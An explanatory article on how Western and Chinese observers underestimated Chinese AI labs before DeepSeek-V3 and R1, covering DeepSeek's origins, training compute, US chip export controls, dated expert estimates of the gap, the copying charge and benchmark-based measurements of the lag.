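# Western underestimation of Chinese AI labs before DeepSeek-V3 and R1

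## DeepSeek, its models and the chips it used

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, that develops large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. It publishes most of its models for anyone to download. In 2023 and 2024, many Western analysts, investors and officials believed that Chinese labs were years behind American ones and could not train a leading model cheaply. Two DeepSeek releases undermined that belief. V3 came out on 26 December 2024, with a stated cost of $5.576 million for its final training run. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek (2025) released R1 and described its performance as on par with o1, which OpenAI had released in full less than seven weeks earlier. On 27 January, Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to train such models, lost about $590 billion in market value.

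DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng co-founded in 2015 to trade securities with mathematical models. By 2021 the fund managed about 100 billion yuan, roughly 15 billion dollars. In April 2023 it announced a research lab for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that could match people at intellectual work in general. On 17 July 2023 the lab became a separate company with Liang as chief executive, and High-Flyer funded it. In *The Madness of High-Flyer*, an interview with Lily Yu (2023), Liang said that venture capital firms wanted products and an early exit, which conflicted with a plan to put research first.

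High-Flyer also had the chips needed for training. It had bought graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out thousands of calculations at once, in bulk before ChatGPT made them scarce. According to Yu, it spent about 200 million yuan on its first cluster, Firefly I, which had 1,100 GPUs, and about 1 billion yuan on Firefly II, which it began in 2021 and which had about 10,000 Nvidia A100s. The magazine Caijing counted no more than five companies in China with over 10,000 GPUs. High-Flyer reportedly had its stock of A100s before the United States restricted the chip in August 2022.

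### What training a model involves

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. Its predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, developers run trillions of tokens of existing text through the model. At each step, a computer compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make those tokens more likely. Through this repetition, the model learns grammar, facts, programming and some ability to solve problems. Developers then train it in shorter stages to answer questions and carry out instructions.

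In the simplest design, a model uses all its parameters to process every token. V3 is a mixture of experts, which saves computation by using only a few of its many sub-networks for each token. V3's router chooses these sub-networks afresh for every token in almost every layer of the model. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek open-sources new AI model with 671B parameters* (2024) simplifies this, describing a router that sends each prompt to the sub-network best equipped to answer it. According to the announcement from DeepSeek (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters and activates 37 billion of them for each token, about one in eighteen.

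Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights active for each token and D is the number of tokens. With 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens, V3 comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Labs more often count in GPU-hours, one chip working for one hour, because that is how they price hardware. V3 took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, or 2,048 chips running for some eight weeks.

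Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, compared that number with the figure for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024 and trained on a similar amount of text. Llama took 30.84 million GPU-hours, eleven times as many. It is not a mixture of experts, so it uses all 405 billion of its weights for every token, about eleven times the 37 billion that DeepSeek-V3 uses. The difference in GPU-hours could therefore come largely from DeepSeek's sparse design, and DeepSeek had been publishing on such designs since January 2024.

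DeepSeek released V3 and R1 with open weights, meaning that it published the models' trained parameters so anyone can download and run them. It also published technical reports describing its models' design, training and test results, but not the training data. OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-4 and its successors up to o1 private and sold access to the models.

R1, unlike V3, is a reasoning model, which means it was trained further to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. This helps most in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek built R1 on V3's pretrained weights and released it with six smaller models it had made by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

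### Releases from March 2023 to January 2025

DeepSeek released its first public model, a small one for programming, in early November 2023. The table starts with DeepSeek's first general model and lists its main releases alongside OpenAI's.

| Date | Lab | Release | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | Frontier model, closed weights |
| 29 November 2023 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek LLM | General model, close to Meta's Llama in design |
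| January 2024 | DeepSeek | DeepSeekMoE | Its first mixture of experts |
| February 2024 | DeepSeek | DeepSeekMath | Small model for mathematics |
| Early May 2024 | DeepSeek | V2 | Larger mixture of experts, with a new way to save memory |
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4o | Faster, cheaper successor to GPT-4 |
| June 2024 | DeepSeek | Coder-V2 | Version of V2 for programming |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-preview | OpenAI's first reasoning model |
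| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | Reasoning model on DeepSeek's website, no weights |
| 5 December 2024 | OpenAI | o1 | Full version of o1-preview |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek | V3 | General model, open weights |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek | R1 | Reasoning model, open weights |

Alibaba (with its Qwen models), Zhipu, Moonshot and 01.AI were also training large language models in China in these years.

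A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. The gap is the time between an American model reaching some level of ability and the first Chinese model reaching it. Release dates measure it only roughly. R1 came out a little over four months after o1-preview and less than seven weeks after the full o1, so even for someone who accepts DeepSeek's claim of parity, the gap depends on which OpenAI release first reached that level.

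DeepSeek also put a forerunner of R1, R1-Lite-Preview, on its website ten weeks after o1-preview came out and more than two months before Nvidia's shares fell. DeepLearning.AI's *Reasoning Revealed* described its performance as comparable with o1-preview's on several tests of mathematics and problem solving. Anyone could try it free, up to 50 messages a day, and read its reasoning steps, whereas OpenAI hid o1-preview's. It was a smaller model than R1, as DeepLearning.AI later noted in *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, and DeepSeek had promised to release the weights but gave no date.

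### Export controls and Nvidia's chips for China

US export controls limit sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China in order to slow Chinese progress in AI, especially for military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence to export any chip above a performance threshold it sets, and by default denies licences for China.

On 26 August 2022, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China, according to a filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022). The Bureau issued the general rule six weeks later, on 7 October. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls* called the controls unprecedented.

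One of the 2022 thresholds was 600 gigabytes per second for the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and the H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links. The Congressional Research Service, in *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), puts both at 400 gigabytes per second, while the Washington think tank CSIS gives 300 for the H800 in *Where the Chips Fall*. Nvidia slowed the links but not the chips' AI arithmetic, so the H800 remained a strong chip for training, and DeepSeek used it to train V3.

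In October 2023 the Bureau closed that route by judging chips on total processing performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. The main threshold for data-centre chips was 4,800. The A100 comes to 4,992 and the H100 and H800 to about 15,800. On 17 October Nvidia (2023) told investors that the new rule, which was to take effect thirty days after publication, covered all of these chips and the A800. On 23 October, however, the government told Nvidia that the controls applied immediately, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). Nvidia then designed the H20, an H100 with fewer working cores but fast memory and a total processing performance of 2,368. The Congressional Research Service describes it as a chip for inference, which means running a finished model.

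The December 2024 round of US export controls covered high-bandwidth memory, chipmaking tools and 140 Chinese and China-linked companies, but added no Nvidia GPU to the controlled list. Nvidia kept selling the H20, although it uses high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia (2025) reported 4.6 billion dollars of H20 sales in the quarter to 27 April 2025, all before a licence requirement stopped them on 9 April.

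| Chip | After October 2022 | After October 2023 | After December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H100 | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H800 | Allowed | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H20 | Not yet on sale | Allowed | Allowed until 9 April 2025 |

The rules have changed several times since. Washington licensed some H20 sales in August 2025 and small amounts of the stronger H200 in February 2026, according to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026). In November 2026, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in a quarter, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

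Suppliers could lawfully ship the H800 to China for only about seven months, from the spring of 2023 to October 2023, and DeepSeek trained V3 on such chips a year later. That is not in itself a breach, since the rules restrict sales, not the use of chips already in the country. It is less clear how many chips DeepSeek had. In November 2024 the newsletter ChinaTalk published *Deepseek*, a translated interview with Liang. Its introduction included a guess by Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, a generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. DeepSeek had publicly acknowledged 10,000 A100s. ChinaTalk called the difference "orders of magnitude", which is too strong, since five times as many chips, each about three times as fast if none were H20s, would give roughly sixteen times the computing power.

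### Three beliefs about Chinese labs

People who doubted Chinese AI in these years often conflated the beliefs that Chinese models were far behind, that Chinese labs trained inefficiently, and that they copied rather than invented. Some people in China shared these beliefs, and all three appear in the July 2024 interview with Liang that ChinaTalk translated. He repeated the common estimate that Chinese AI was one or two years behind. He also said DeepSeek estimated that the best Chinese labs needed twice the computing power for the same result because their model structure and training methods were weaker, and perhaps double that because they got less out of their data, which would make four times in all. The real gap, he said, was "the difference between originality and imitation".

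The beliefs that Chinese labs were inefficient, that they copied others and that they were far behind could each be true without the others. An inefficient lab can keep up if it has enough chips and money, and an efficient one can fall behind if it has too few chips. Either kind of lab can copy. Liang told Yu in 2023 that replicating a model from public papers and code costs very little, whereas research is expensive because it takes so many experiments and comparisons. V3's low training cost is therefore good evidence against inefficiency but little evidence against imitation. Testing the charge of imitation requires checking the technical reports for new methods and finding out whether other labs adopted them. Dated test scores can show whether Chinese models were far behind.

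By January 2025 DeepSeek had been publishing models and technical reports for more than a year. It wrote in the V3 report that it had already validated the design's two main features in V2, in May 2024. Analysts and investors had good reason to be surprised if V3 and R1 went far beyond that earlier work, but much less reason if an attentive reader of the public reports could have predicted most of it by the autumn of 2024.

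## What analysts and technology executives said about the gap in 2023 and 2024

Between April 2023 and the release of DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, researchers, investors and executives publicly estimated the gap at anywhere from almost nothing to three years. Most were answering questions in interviews or on stage, and few said which models they were comparing. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023), the first entry in the table, did compare named models.

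| Date | Speaker | Size of the gap | Reason or evidence given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Ding and Xiao, political scientists | "Not far behind" | Model sizes and test scores |
| June 2023 | Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding | At least two or three years | Reliance on US research and chips, censorship, regulation |
| June 2023 | Jeffrey Ding | One and a half to two years, for GPT-3 | Commercial targets at Chinese labs |
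| October 2023 | Eric Schmidt, former head of Google | "A couple years" | Late start, too few chips, too little Chinese text |
| 21 February 2024 | More than a dozen industry insiders | At least one year, perhaps growing | Reliance on US models |
| 21 February 2024 | Jenny Xiao, by then an investor | Two to three years | Weakness of models built from scratch |
| 3 April 2024 | Joe Tsai, chairman of Alibaba | Two years | US chip restrictions |
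| 7 May 2024 | Eric Schmidt | Two or three years | Chip shortages |
| 21 May 2024 | Eric Schmidt | About two years | Chip restrictions, less investment |
| July 2024 | Liang Wenfeng, head of DeepSeek | One or two years, as commonly said; four times the computing power | Weaker model structure, training and use of data |
| September 2024 | Kai-Fu Lee, founder of 01.AI | Six to nine months; 15 for weaker labs | None |
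| 16 October 2024 | Kai-Fu Lee | Five months | A ranking by blind user votes |
| November 2024 | Eric Schmidt | Level or "very close behind" | New Chinese models |
| 18 November 2024 | Eric Schmidt | US falling behind | Subsidies, electricity, enough chips |

### Ding, Xiao and Toner in 2023

Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University and Jenny Xiao of Columbia University examined 26 large models that Chinese labs released between 2020 and 2022. They selected the models for their significance, measured by parameter count and training compute. They recorded each model's developers, funders, data, chips and test results, and interviewed researchers at leading Chinese labs. Many of the models were trained only on Chinese text, which made them hard to compare with Western models.

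Ding and Xiao nevertheless judged the best Chinese models "not far behind" the best in the West, based partly on their size and partly on their test scores. OpenAI announced GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. Huawei and its partners had PanGu-α, with 207 billion, eleven months later, and the server maker Inspur had a model with 245 billion by October 2021. On test scores, the English version of Baidu's ERNIE 3.0, for instance, set a record in 2021 on SuperGLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks.

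A large model can still be weak if it is trained on too little text, and the study contains signs of this. Huawei's team stopped training its largest model after 40 billion tokens, having used about a fifth of the computing that went into GPT-3. Alibaba cut the training of its PLUG model from a planned 120 days to 35. GPT-3 was also an outdated comparison, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the study came out.

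Two months later, the same two researchers gave a much harsher assessment. In a *Foreign Affairs* article with Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), they wrote that China trailed in language models by "years, not months". Their estimate came from Chinese AI researchers, who told them that Chinese models were at least two or three years behind. The three writers did not say how many researchers they had asked or which models those researchers meant.

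They also pointed out that when the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed lab, announced in 2021 that WuDao 2.0 had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, the lab had reached that number by adding up several separate models. When Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023, it showed only prerecorded answers, and people who later tried the bot found that it struggled with basic arithmetic and translation. Of the models they had studied, 17 ran on Nvidia chips and three on Chinese ones. Censorship also burdened developers, because they have only crude ways of controlling what a model will write. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models could not even count to ten, since eight and nine recall 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests.

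These examples are better evidence than the anonymous estimate because readers could check them, and they show that the best-known Chinese models of the time were poor. They are weaker evidence of how long catching up would take. Dependence on Nvidia holds back a lab that cannot get its chips, but High-Flyer already had about 10,000. Censorship affects companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public most, whereas DeepSeek began by publishing models for developers. None of the 26 models came from DeepSeek, which became a company a month after the article appeared.

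In another interview that June, *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, Ding gave a smaller figure, saying that Chinese labs had matched GPT-3 about one and a half to two years after its release. The two figures can both be right because Ding was timing a level that Chinese labs had already reached, while the *Foreign Affairs* estimate was a forecast about the newest American models, which no Chinese lab had yet matched. Applied to GPT-4, "two or three years" meant a Chinese equivalent between March 2025 and March 2026, a prediction that can be checked against dated test scores.

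Ding attributed the lag to commercial pressure. He said OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI lab, were free to experiment, while the labs at Alibaba and Tencent had to meet commercial targets and so funded a type of model only after someone else had shown that it worked. Among the 26 Chinese projects, he had found none like InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that learned from human ratings of its answers and led to ChatGPT. If Ding was right, a well-funded Chinese lab without commercial targets, such as the one High-Flyer had announced two months earlier, might do better.

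This scepticism was partly a correction to earlier overestimation of China, which Ding called the most common mistake in the field. In November 2017, Eric Schmidt told a Washington conference that the United States would keep its lead for five years and that China would then catch up "extremely quickly", according to the World Economic Forum's *The US is losing to China in the AI race* (2017). Five years later, in November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Chinese companies had nothing comparable.

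The article was also meant to influence the American debate over AI regulation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had warned at a Senate hearing in May 2023 that regulation might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Toner, Xiao and Ding replied that such fears were overblown, as CSET put it in a summary, and that the United States could therefore regulate without losing its lead. They likened the fear of Chinese AI to the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials planned for Soviet arsenals that did not exist. This political purpose does not make their estimate wrong, but they were guarding against overestimating Chinese AI, and in 2024 underestimating it became the more common error.

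### Eric Schmidt's changing estimates

Eric Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and later chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. In October 2023, he told a Harvard audience that China was "a couple years behind", according to the Harvard Gazette's *A tech warning*. He said China had started late, was short of Chinese-language training text, and had lost access to the best chips a year earlier. He also predicted that "they're going to win". After his first trip to China in three years, he told TIME that the country was two to three years behind and would catch up "if we stop running".

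On 7 May 2024, Schmidt repeated the estimate of two or three years on Bloomberg TV and called it "an eternity" (Barinka, Hyde and Alba, 2024, *Eric Schmidt on buying TikTok*). Two weeks later, Gardels published an interview in *Mapping AI’s Rapid Advance* in which Schmidt gave a similar estimate of about two years but said this was "not very far away".

He also told Gardels that essentially all the work he was shown on his latest visit to China had started from Western open-source models. He said at least four Chinese companies, "the obvious big tech companies", were trying to train large models. That description leaves out DeepSeek, a hedge fund offshoot that had released V2 earlier that month and had already drawn praise from several American specialists. He was less categorical about chips than many officials. He said a lab with slower chips could reach the same result by using more of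 them, so the restrictions were a "cost tax" that would delay China without stopping it.

In November 2024, Schmidt abandoned his estimate that China was two to two and a half years behind. "I'm now wrong", he said in a Bloomberg interview transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*. He said Chinese companies had released rivals to the best American models in the previous couple of weeks, "which I never thought would be possible". He named Alibaba's Qwen and a model transcribed as "Hongyong", most likely Tencent's Hunyuan. On 18 November he told another Harvard audience that the United States was falling behind, according to The Harvard Crimson. He said restricting hardware had "worked for a while", but Chinese firms "appear to have been able to assemble enough chips". The Crimson's reporters took this to mean that China now built chips as good as American ones, but the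 quoted words don't establish that, since a company can also assemble chips by buying them.

Schmidt had not mentioned DeepSeek, and V3 was still more than five weeks away. Schmidt, one of the most prominent people to have said that China was years behind, had thus changed his mind because of other Chinese labs. In mid-December he said that China had caught up over the previous six months, Fox Business reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt calls for 'unplugging' AI systems*. Tobin and Metz had already reported in The New York Times in July 2024, in *China closing the AI gap with the rest of the world*, that several Chinese companies had released systems to rival the leading American ones. The following month Omaar (2024) wrote in *How Innovative Is China in AI?*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, that it was "only a matter of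 time" before China caught up.

Schmidt's estimate changed too much between May and November for the progress of Chinese labs alone to explain it. To close a two-year gap in those six months, they would have had to make thirty months of American progress, five times the American pace. He had probably overestimated the gap in May, as he admitted, and perhaps underestimated it in November. Barinka and colleagues note that he had made rivalry with China a main concern through a policy group, the Special Competitive Studies Project. A narrow American lead and a lost one are both arguments for spending more on the race, so his policy advice gave him little reason to get the size of the gap exactly right.

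### The charge of copying

By early 2024, people who said China was behind in AI usually also said that it copied Western models. *China's Rush to Dominate A.I. Comes With a Twist* (Mozur, Liu and Metz, 2024), a New York Times article, drew on interviews with more than a dozen industry insiders and engineers, who put China at least a year behind and possibly slipping further. Xiao, one of the three people who wrote the *Foreign Affairs* article and by then a partner at the investment firm Leonis Capital, repeated its estimate of two to three years. Readers of both articles might have mistaken this for a second opinion. She also said that the models Chinese companies built from scratch "aren't very good", so many companies used "fine-tuned versions of Western models", which they had trained a little further.

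Mozur and colleagues' main example was 01.AI, a start-up that Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, had founded earlier in 2023. Its model Yi-34B came out that November and topped a leaderboard for open models. According to the article, some of its technology came from Meta's Llama, which 01.AI had built on by "training its system with new data".

The story began on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. A developer with the username ehartford thanked 01.AI for an excellent model, pointed out that it had exactly Llama's architecture except for two renamed components, and asked the company to restore the usual names so that existing software would work with it. The company's open-source director agreed, apologised for an "oversight" and explained that his team had changed the names during experiments. Other users were angrier and accused 01.AI of dodging Llama's licence.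 In the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model*, ehartford later dismissed the controversy, saying that open-source developers often borrow one another's designs.

A model's architecture specifies which calculations it performs and in what order. A company that fine-tunes Llama uses both its architecture and Meta's trained weights, which took months of computing to produce. A company that borrows only the architecture starts with random weights and has to do all the pretraining itself. Lee told Mozur and colleagues that 01.AI had used Llama in the way most AI companies did, and had trained its model from scratch with its own data and algorithms.

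EleutherAI, a research group that had released its own language models, took Lee's side and argued that the Times had misread the Hugging Face discussion. Its researchers went through the differences between Llama 2 and the transformer, the design that Google published in 2017 and that nearly all language models follow. Meta had invented none of them. Google researchers had proposed a better activation function, one of the small calculations inside each layer, and a more efficient form of attention, the step in which a model relates each word to earlier ones. Engineers at Zhuiyi Technology, a Chinese company, had developed the method Llama uses to keep track of word order. EleutherAI argued that models differed mostly because of their training data, and Meta had disclosed almost nothing about its own. The group took no position on the wider contest between the United States and China.

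The rebuttal refutes the example but not the general charge. Schmidt had seen the same reliance on Western models. In March 2024, Scott Nover wrote for GZERO Media that researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had reportedly warned Premier Li Qiang of "a serious lack of self-sufficiency" and of dependence on models such as Llama. These accounts describe what most Chinese companies did, but the gap depends on the company with the best model, even if a hundred others fine-tune Llama.

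DeepSeek's first general model, in November 2023, was close to Llama in design, so it was reasonable then to consider the company an imitator. V2 had a new architecture six months later. Yiran Chen, a professor of engineering at Duke University, still told Tobin and Metz in July 2024 that Chinese companies were good at "replicating and improving" American work and less good at inventing something completely new. The same article also described copying in the other direction. A Chinese researcher found that a team at Stanford University had built its model, Llama 3-V, on an open model from China.

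Copying does not imply a long delay either. Toner, Xiao and Ding had compared Chinese developers to a slower cyclist coasting in the leaders' slipstream, who would fall back if the leaders eased off. That comparison fits badly with a gap of years, because a cyclist must stay close to the rider in front to benefit. A reader who had told ChinaTalk in October 2023 that China would lag for a while later made a similar point in a comment below the translation of Liang Wenfeng's interview. The reader admitted the misjudgment and reasoned that repeating something known to be possible is easier than doing it first.

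### What Chinese executives said

Some people who ran Chinese labs also thought China was behind. *Chinese firms lag behind US peers in AI development ‘by two years’* (Le, 2024) reported that Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, put the gap at two years on 3 April 2024, in a podcast with the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Tsai said that American chip restrictions had "definitely affected" Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Alibaba develops Qwen, which helped change Schmidt's mind seven months later. Tsai knew more about Alibaba's models than any outsider, but a company that wants to buy American chips has an interest in emphasizing the harm the restrictions cause.

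Liang Wenfeng was more specific in the July 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated, where he estimated that the best Chinese labs might need four times the computing power of the best foreign ones. One assumption turns that factor into a delay. If a lab's computing power grows by a factor g each year, a fourfold handicap costs it

delay = ln 4 / ln g years

which is one year if its computing power quadruples annually and two years if it doubles. Liang's estimate therefore agrees with the one or two years that people commonly quoted, provided that Chinese labs had as many chips as American ones. With fewer chips they would be further behind, and Liang said that chip bans, not money, were DeepSeek's problem. He was describing Chinese labs in general, and DeepSeek was trying to reduce the handicap. Llama's structure, which he said was reasonable for a company that wanted a product quickly,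 was by his estimate two generations behind the best in training efficiency and running costs. A lab that copied it took over that disadvantage too.

He also said that when ChatGPT appeared, Chinese investors and large technology companies "all thought that the gap was too big" and chose to work on applications. His interviewer mentioned a widespread belief that Americans are good at going from zero to one and the Chinese at going from one to ten. Liang thought V2 had surprised Silicon Valley mainly because people there were used to Chinese companies following others. He said its innovations were "quite ordinary" by American standards.

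People in China therefore underestimated Chinese labs too, and some Western estimates may have come from them. Toner, Xiao and Ding took their figure from Chinese researchers, and Schmidt formed his on visits to China. If their sources shared the lack of confidence that Liang described, agreement between Chinese and Western experts was weaker evidence for the estimates than it seemed.

### Which gap the numbers measured

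Some of the figures in circulation were not clearly about AI models. Semafor's *China is falling behind in race to become AI superpower* (May 2024) cited researchers in the journal Nature who put China five to ten years behind the United States. The surrounding passage is about advanced chips and does not make clear whether the estimate refers to making chips or building AI. Large estimates have persisted in later coverage, and DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) describes China as having once been "up to five years behind" in leading AI. No speaker in the table gave a figure above three years, although Toner, Xiao and Ding allowed that the true gap might be larger than their estimates. Later accounts can therefore overstate how badly people misjudged Chinese labs.

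Kai-Fu Lee estimated a smaller gap than most, and his estimates fell quickly. In May 2024 he told Rai (2024) that "when GPT-5 comes, we will be steps behind", and that 01.AI would concentrate on affordable models. At a private equity conference in Beijing that September, he put the top Chinese models six to nine months behind and the less advanced ones about 15 months behind, according to NBC New York's *China's AI models lag their U.S. counterparts by 6 to 9 months*. Unlike most other speakers, he distinguished the best labs from the rest. However, his listeners were investors, and Rai had reported in May that 01.AI was raising money.

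By 16 October Lee had lowered his estimate of the gap to five months. *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (TMTPost, 2024) reported that he was presenting Yi-Lightning, his company's new model, so he was not a neutral judge. But this time he based his estimate on LMSYS, a public ranking for which users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. Yi-Lightning had overtaken the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released five months earlier, on 13 May. After R1, he told Reuters in an interview carried by The Standard that he had previously thought China was six to nine months behind "in everything". He now thought it was about three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in some other areas.

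Lee's October figure applied to only one American model and one kind of test. OpenAI had released o1-preview in September, and Chinese models had not yet matched its reasoning.

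## How far behind Chinese models scored on tests

The gap between two models on a test is measured in points. To convert it to months, one finds the first American model that matched the best Chinese model's score and counts the time between their releases. A ten-point lead is equivalent to fewer months when American models are improving faster.

The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two ways to measure the gap in months. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leading country reached the other's current level. The forward-looking gap is how long the other country will take to reach the leader's current level, which is a forecast until it happens. Most people who estimated the gap in 2023 and 2024 did not say which they meant.

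### Epoch AI's index

No single test can track the gap for several years, because models soon get nearly every question right. Epoch AI, a research group that follows AI progress, therefore merges many tests into one score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that model m gets this score on test b:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

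C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the test's difficulty, and α_b is how sharply scores on the test rise with capability. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. If α_b is 1, a model one unit above the test's difficulty scores 73%, and a model four units above it scores 98%.

The researchers start with only the scores. A program adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the formula's predictions fit the real scores as closely as possible. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared, provided enough other models link the tests. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. The public index uses a different scale, described in *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of AI testing in academic papers. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released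 by Anthropic in June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI reported that every frontier model since 2023 had been American and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average. The gap had ranged from four to 14 months. For each day, Epoch took the best Chinese score and counted back to when the leading American model was at that level, treating scores within one point as equal.

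The 14-month gap is how long a Chinese lab took to match GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4, which scores 125.76, on 14 March 2023. Epoch dates the first Chinese model at that level to May 2024. Judging by score and date, this was DeepSeek-V2, which Epoch lists with a score of 125.54 and a release date of 7 May, 420 days (13.8 months) after GPT-4. The table shows the same calculation for two later models.

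| Chinese model | Release | Score | American model near that score | Release | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7 May 2024 | 125.5 | GPT-4 (125.8) | 14 March 2023 | 13.8 |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B | 19 September 2024 | 129.3 | GPT-4o (128.5) | 13 May 2024 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | 136.5 | o1-mini (136.4) | 12 September 2024 | 3.4 |

On these figures, the gap shrank mostly between May and September 2024, before V3 existed. The figures are inexact because Epoch sometimes gives one score to two versions of a model. It scores Gemini 1.5 Pro above Qwen2.5, but that score covers both the version Google announced in February 2024 and an improved one from September. Counting from February would put Qwen2.5 at least seven months behind. V3's lag of 3.4 months, slightly below Epoch's own minimum, is probably too low, because V3's score covers both the December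 model and an update from March 2025.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's error range for V2 runs from 118 to 128. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year on their original scale, or about 13 points a year on the public one. One point therefore corresponds to roughly a month of progress, so V2's true gap could have been several months longer or shorter.

V3 was further behind on other tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by SemiAnalysis, averages four tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge that were popular before reasoning models. V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o 95.5, which would put V3 about seven and a half months behind. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal web page by yaroslavvb, uses the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis and matches V3 with Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024,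 for a gap of 9.8 months. Both gaps are within the seven to ten months that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated in January 2025.

### Stanford's comparison

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* compared the best American and Chinese models on individual tests. The table gives the American lead in percentage points.

| Test | What it contains | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
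|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| MMMU | University-level questions with images | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 31.6 | 3.7 |

The gap narrowed sharply, but part of the narrowing comes from the tests, because a leader scoring near 100% has little room to pull ahead. In Epoch's formula with a slope of 1, a one-unit lead in capability produces a gap of 23 points if the weaker model scores 50%, but only 3 points if it scores 95%. Stanford HAI itself calls MMLU and HumanEval saturated.

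American labs had meanwhile moved ahead on harder problems. On a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, o1 scored 74.4% and GPT-4o scored 9.3%. An easier test would mostly have hidden that difference. The figures for the end of 2024 may also include V3, which came out in the last week of the year, so they are poor evidence of where Chinese labs stood before its release.

LMSYS's Chatbot Arena, which Kai-Fu Lee cited in October 2024, ranks models by blind user votes and has no maximum score. The Decoder's *AI Index 2025 documents continued growth in AI capabilities and adoption* reproduces a chart from the Index in which the best American model had 1,385 points in February 2025 and the best Chinese model had 1,362. Under the usual rating formula, a 23-point lead means users prefer the American model in about 53% of comparisons that don't end in a tie.

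The Index also reports Arena gaps between closed and open-weight models. The best closed model led the best open one by 8.04% in early January 2024 and by 1.70% in February 2025. The later figure matches the difference between 1,385 and 1,362, so the best open model was probably Chinese by then. Percentage gaps are hard to interpret because the rating scale has an arbitrary zero. If the leader was rated about 1,250 in January 2024, its 8% lead was about 90 points, and users preferred it to the best open model in roughly 63% of comparisons. Even the gap at the start of 2024 was therefore modest to an ordinary user.

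### Whether "two or three years" was ever right

Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote in June 2023 that China was at least two or three years behind, which may have been accurate at the time. Baichuan-7B, a Chinese model released that month, scores 86 on Epoch's index, below the 92 of a Meta model of the same size released in February. Epoch has no score for GPT-3, released in 2020, so its index can't show when Western models first reached the level of Chinese models in June 2023. The estimate was wrong as a forecast, because DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 ten months earlier than a two-year lag would have allowed.

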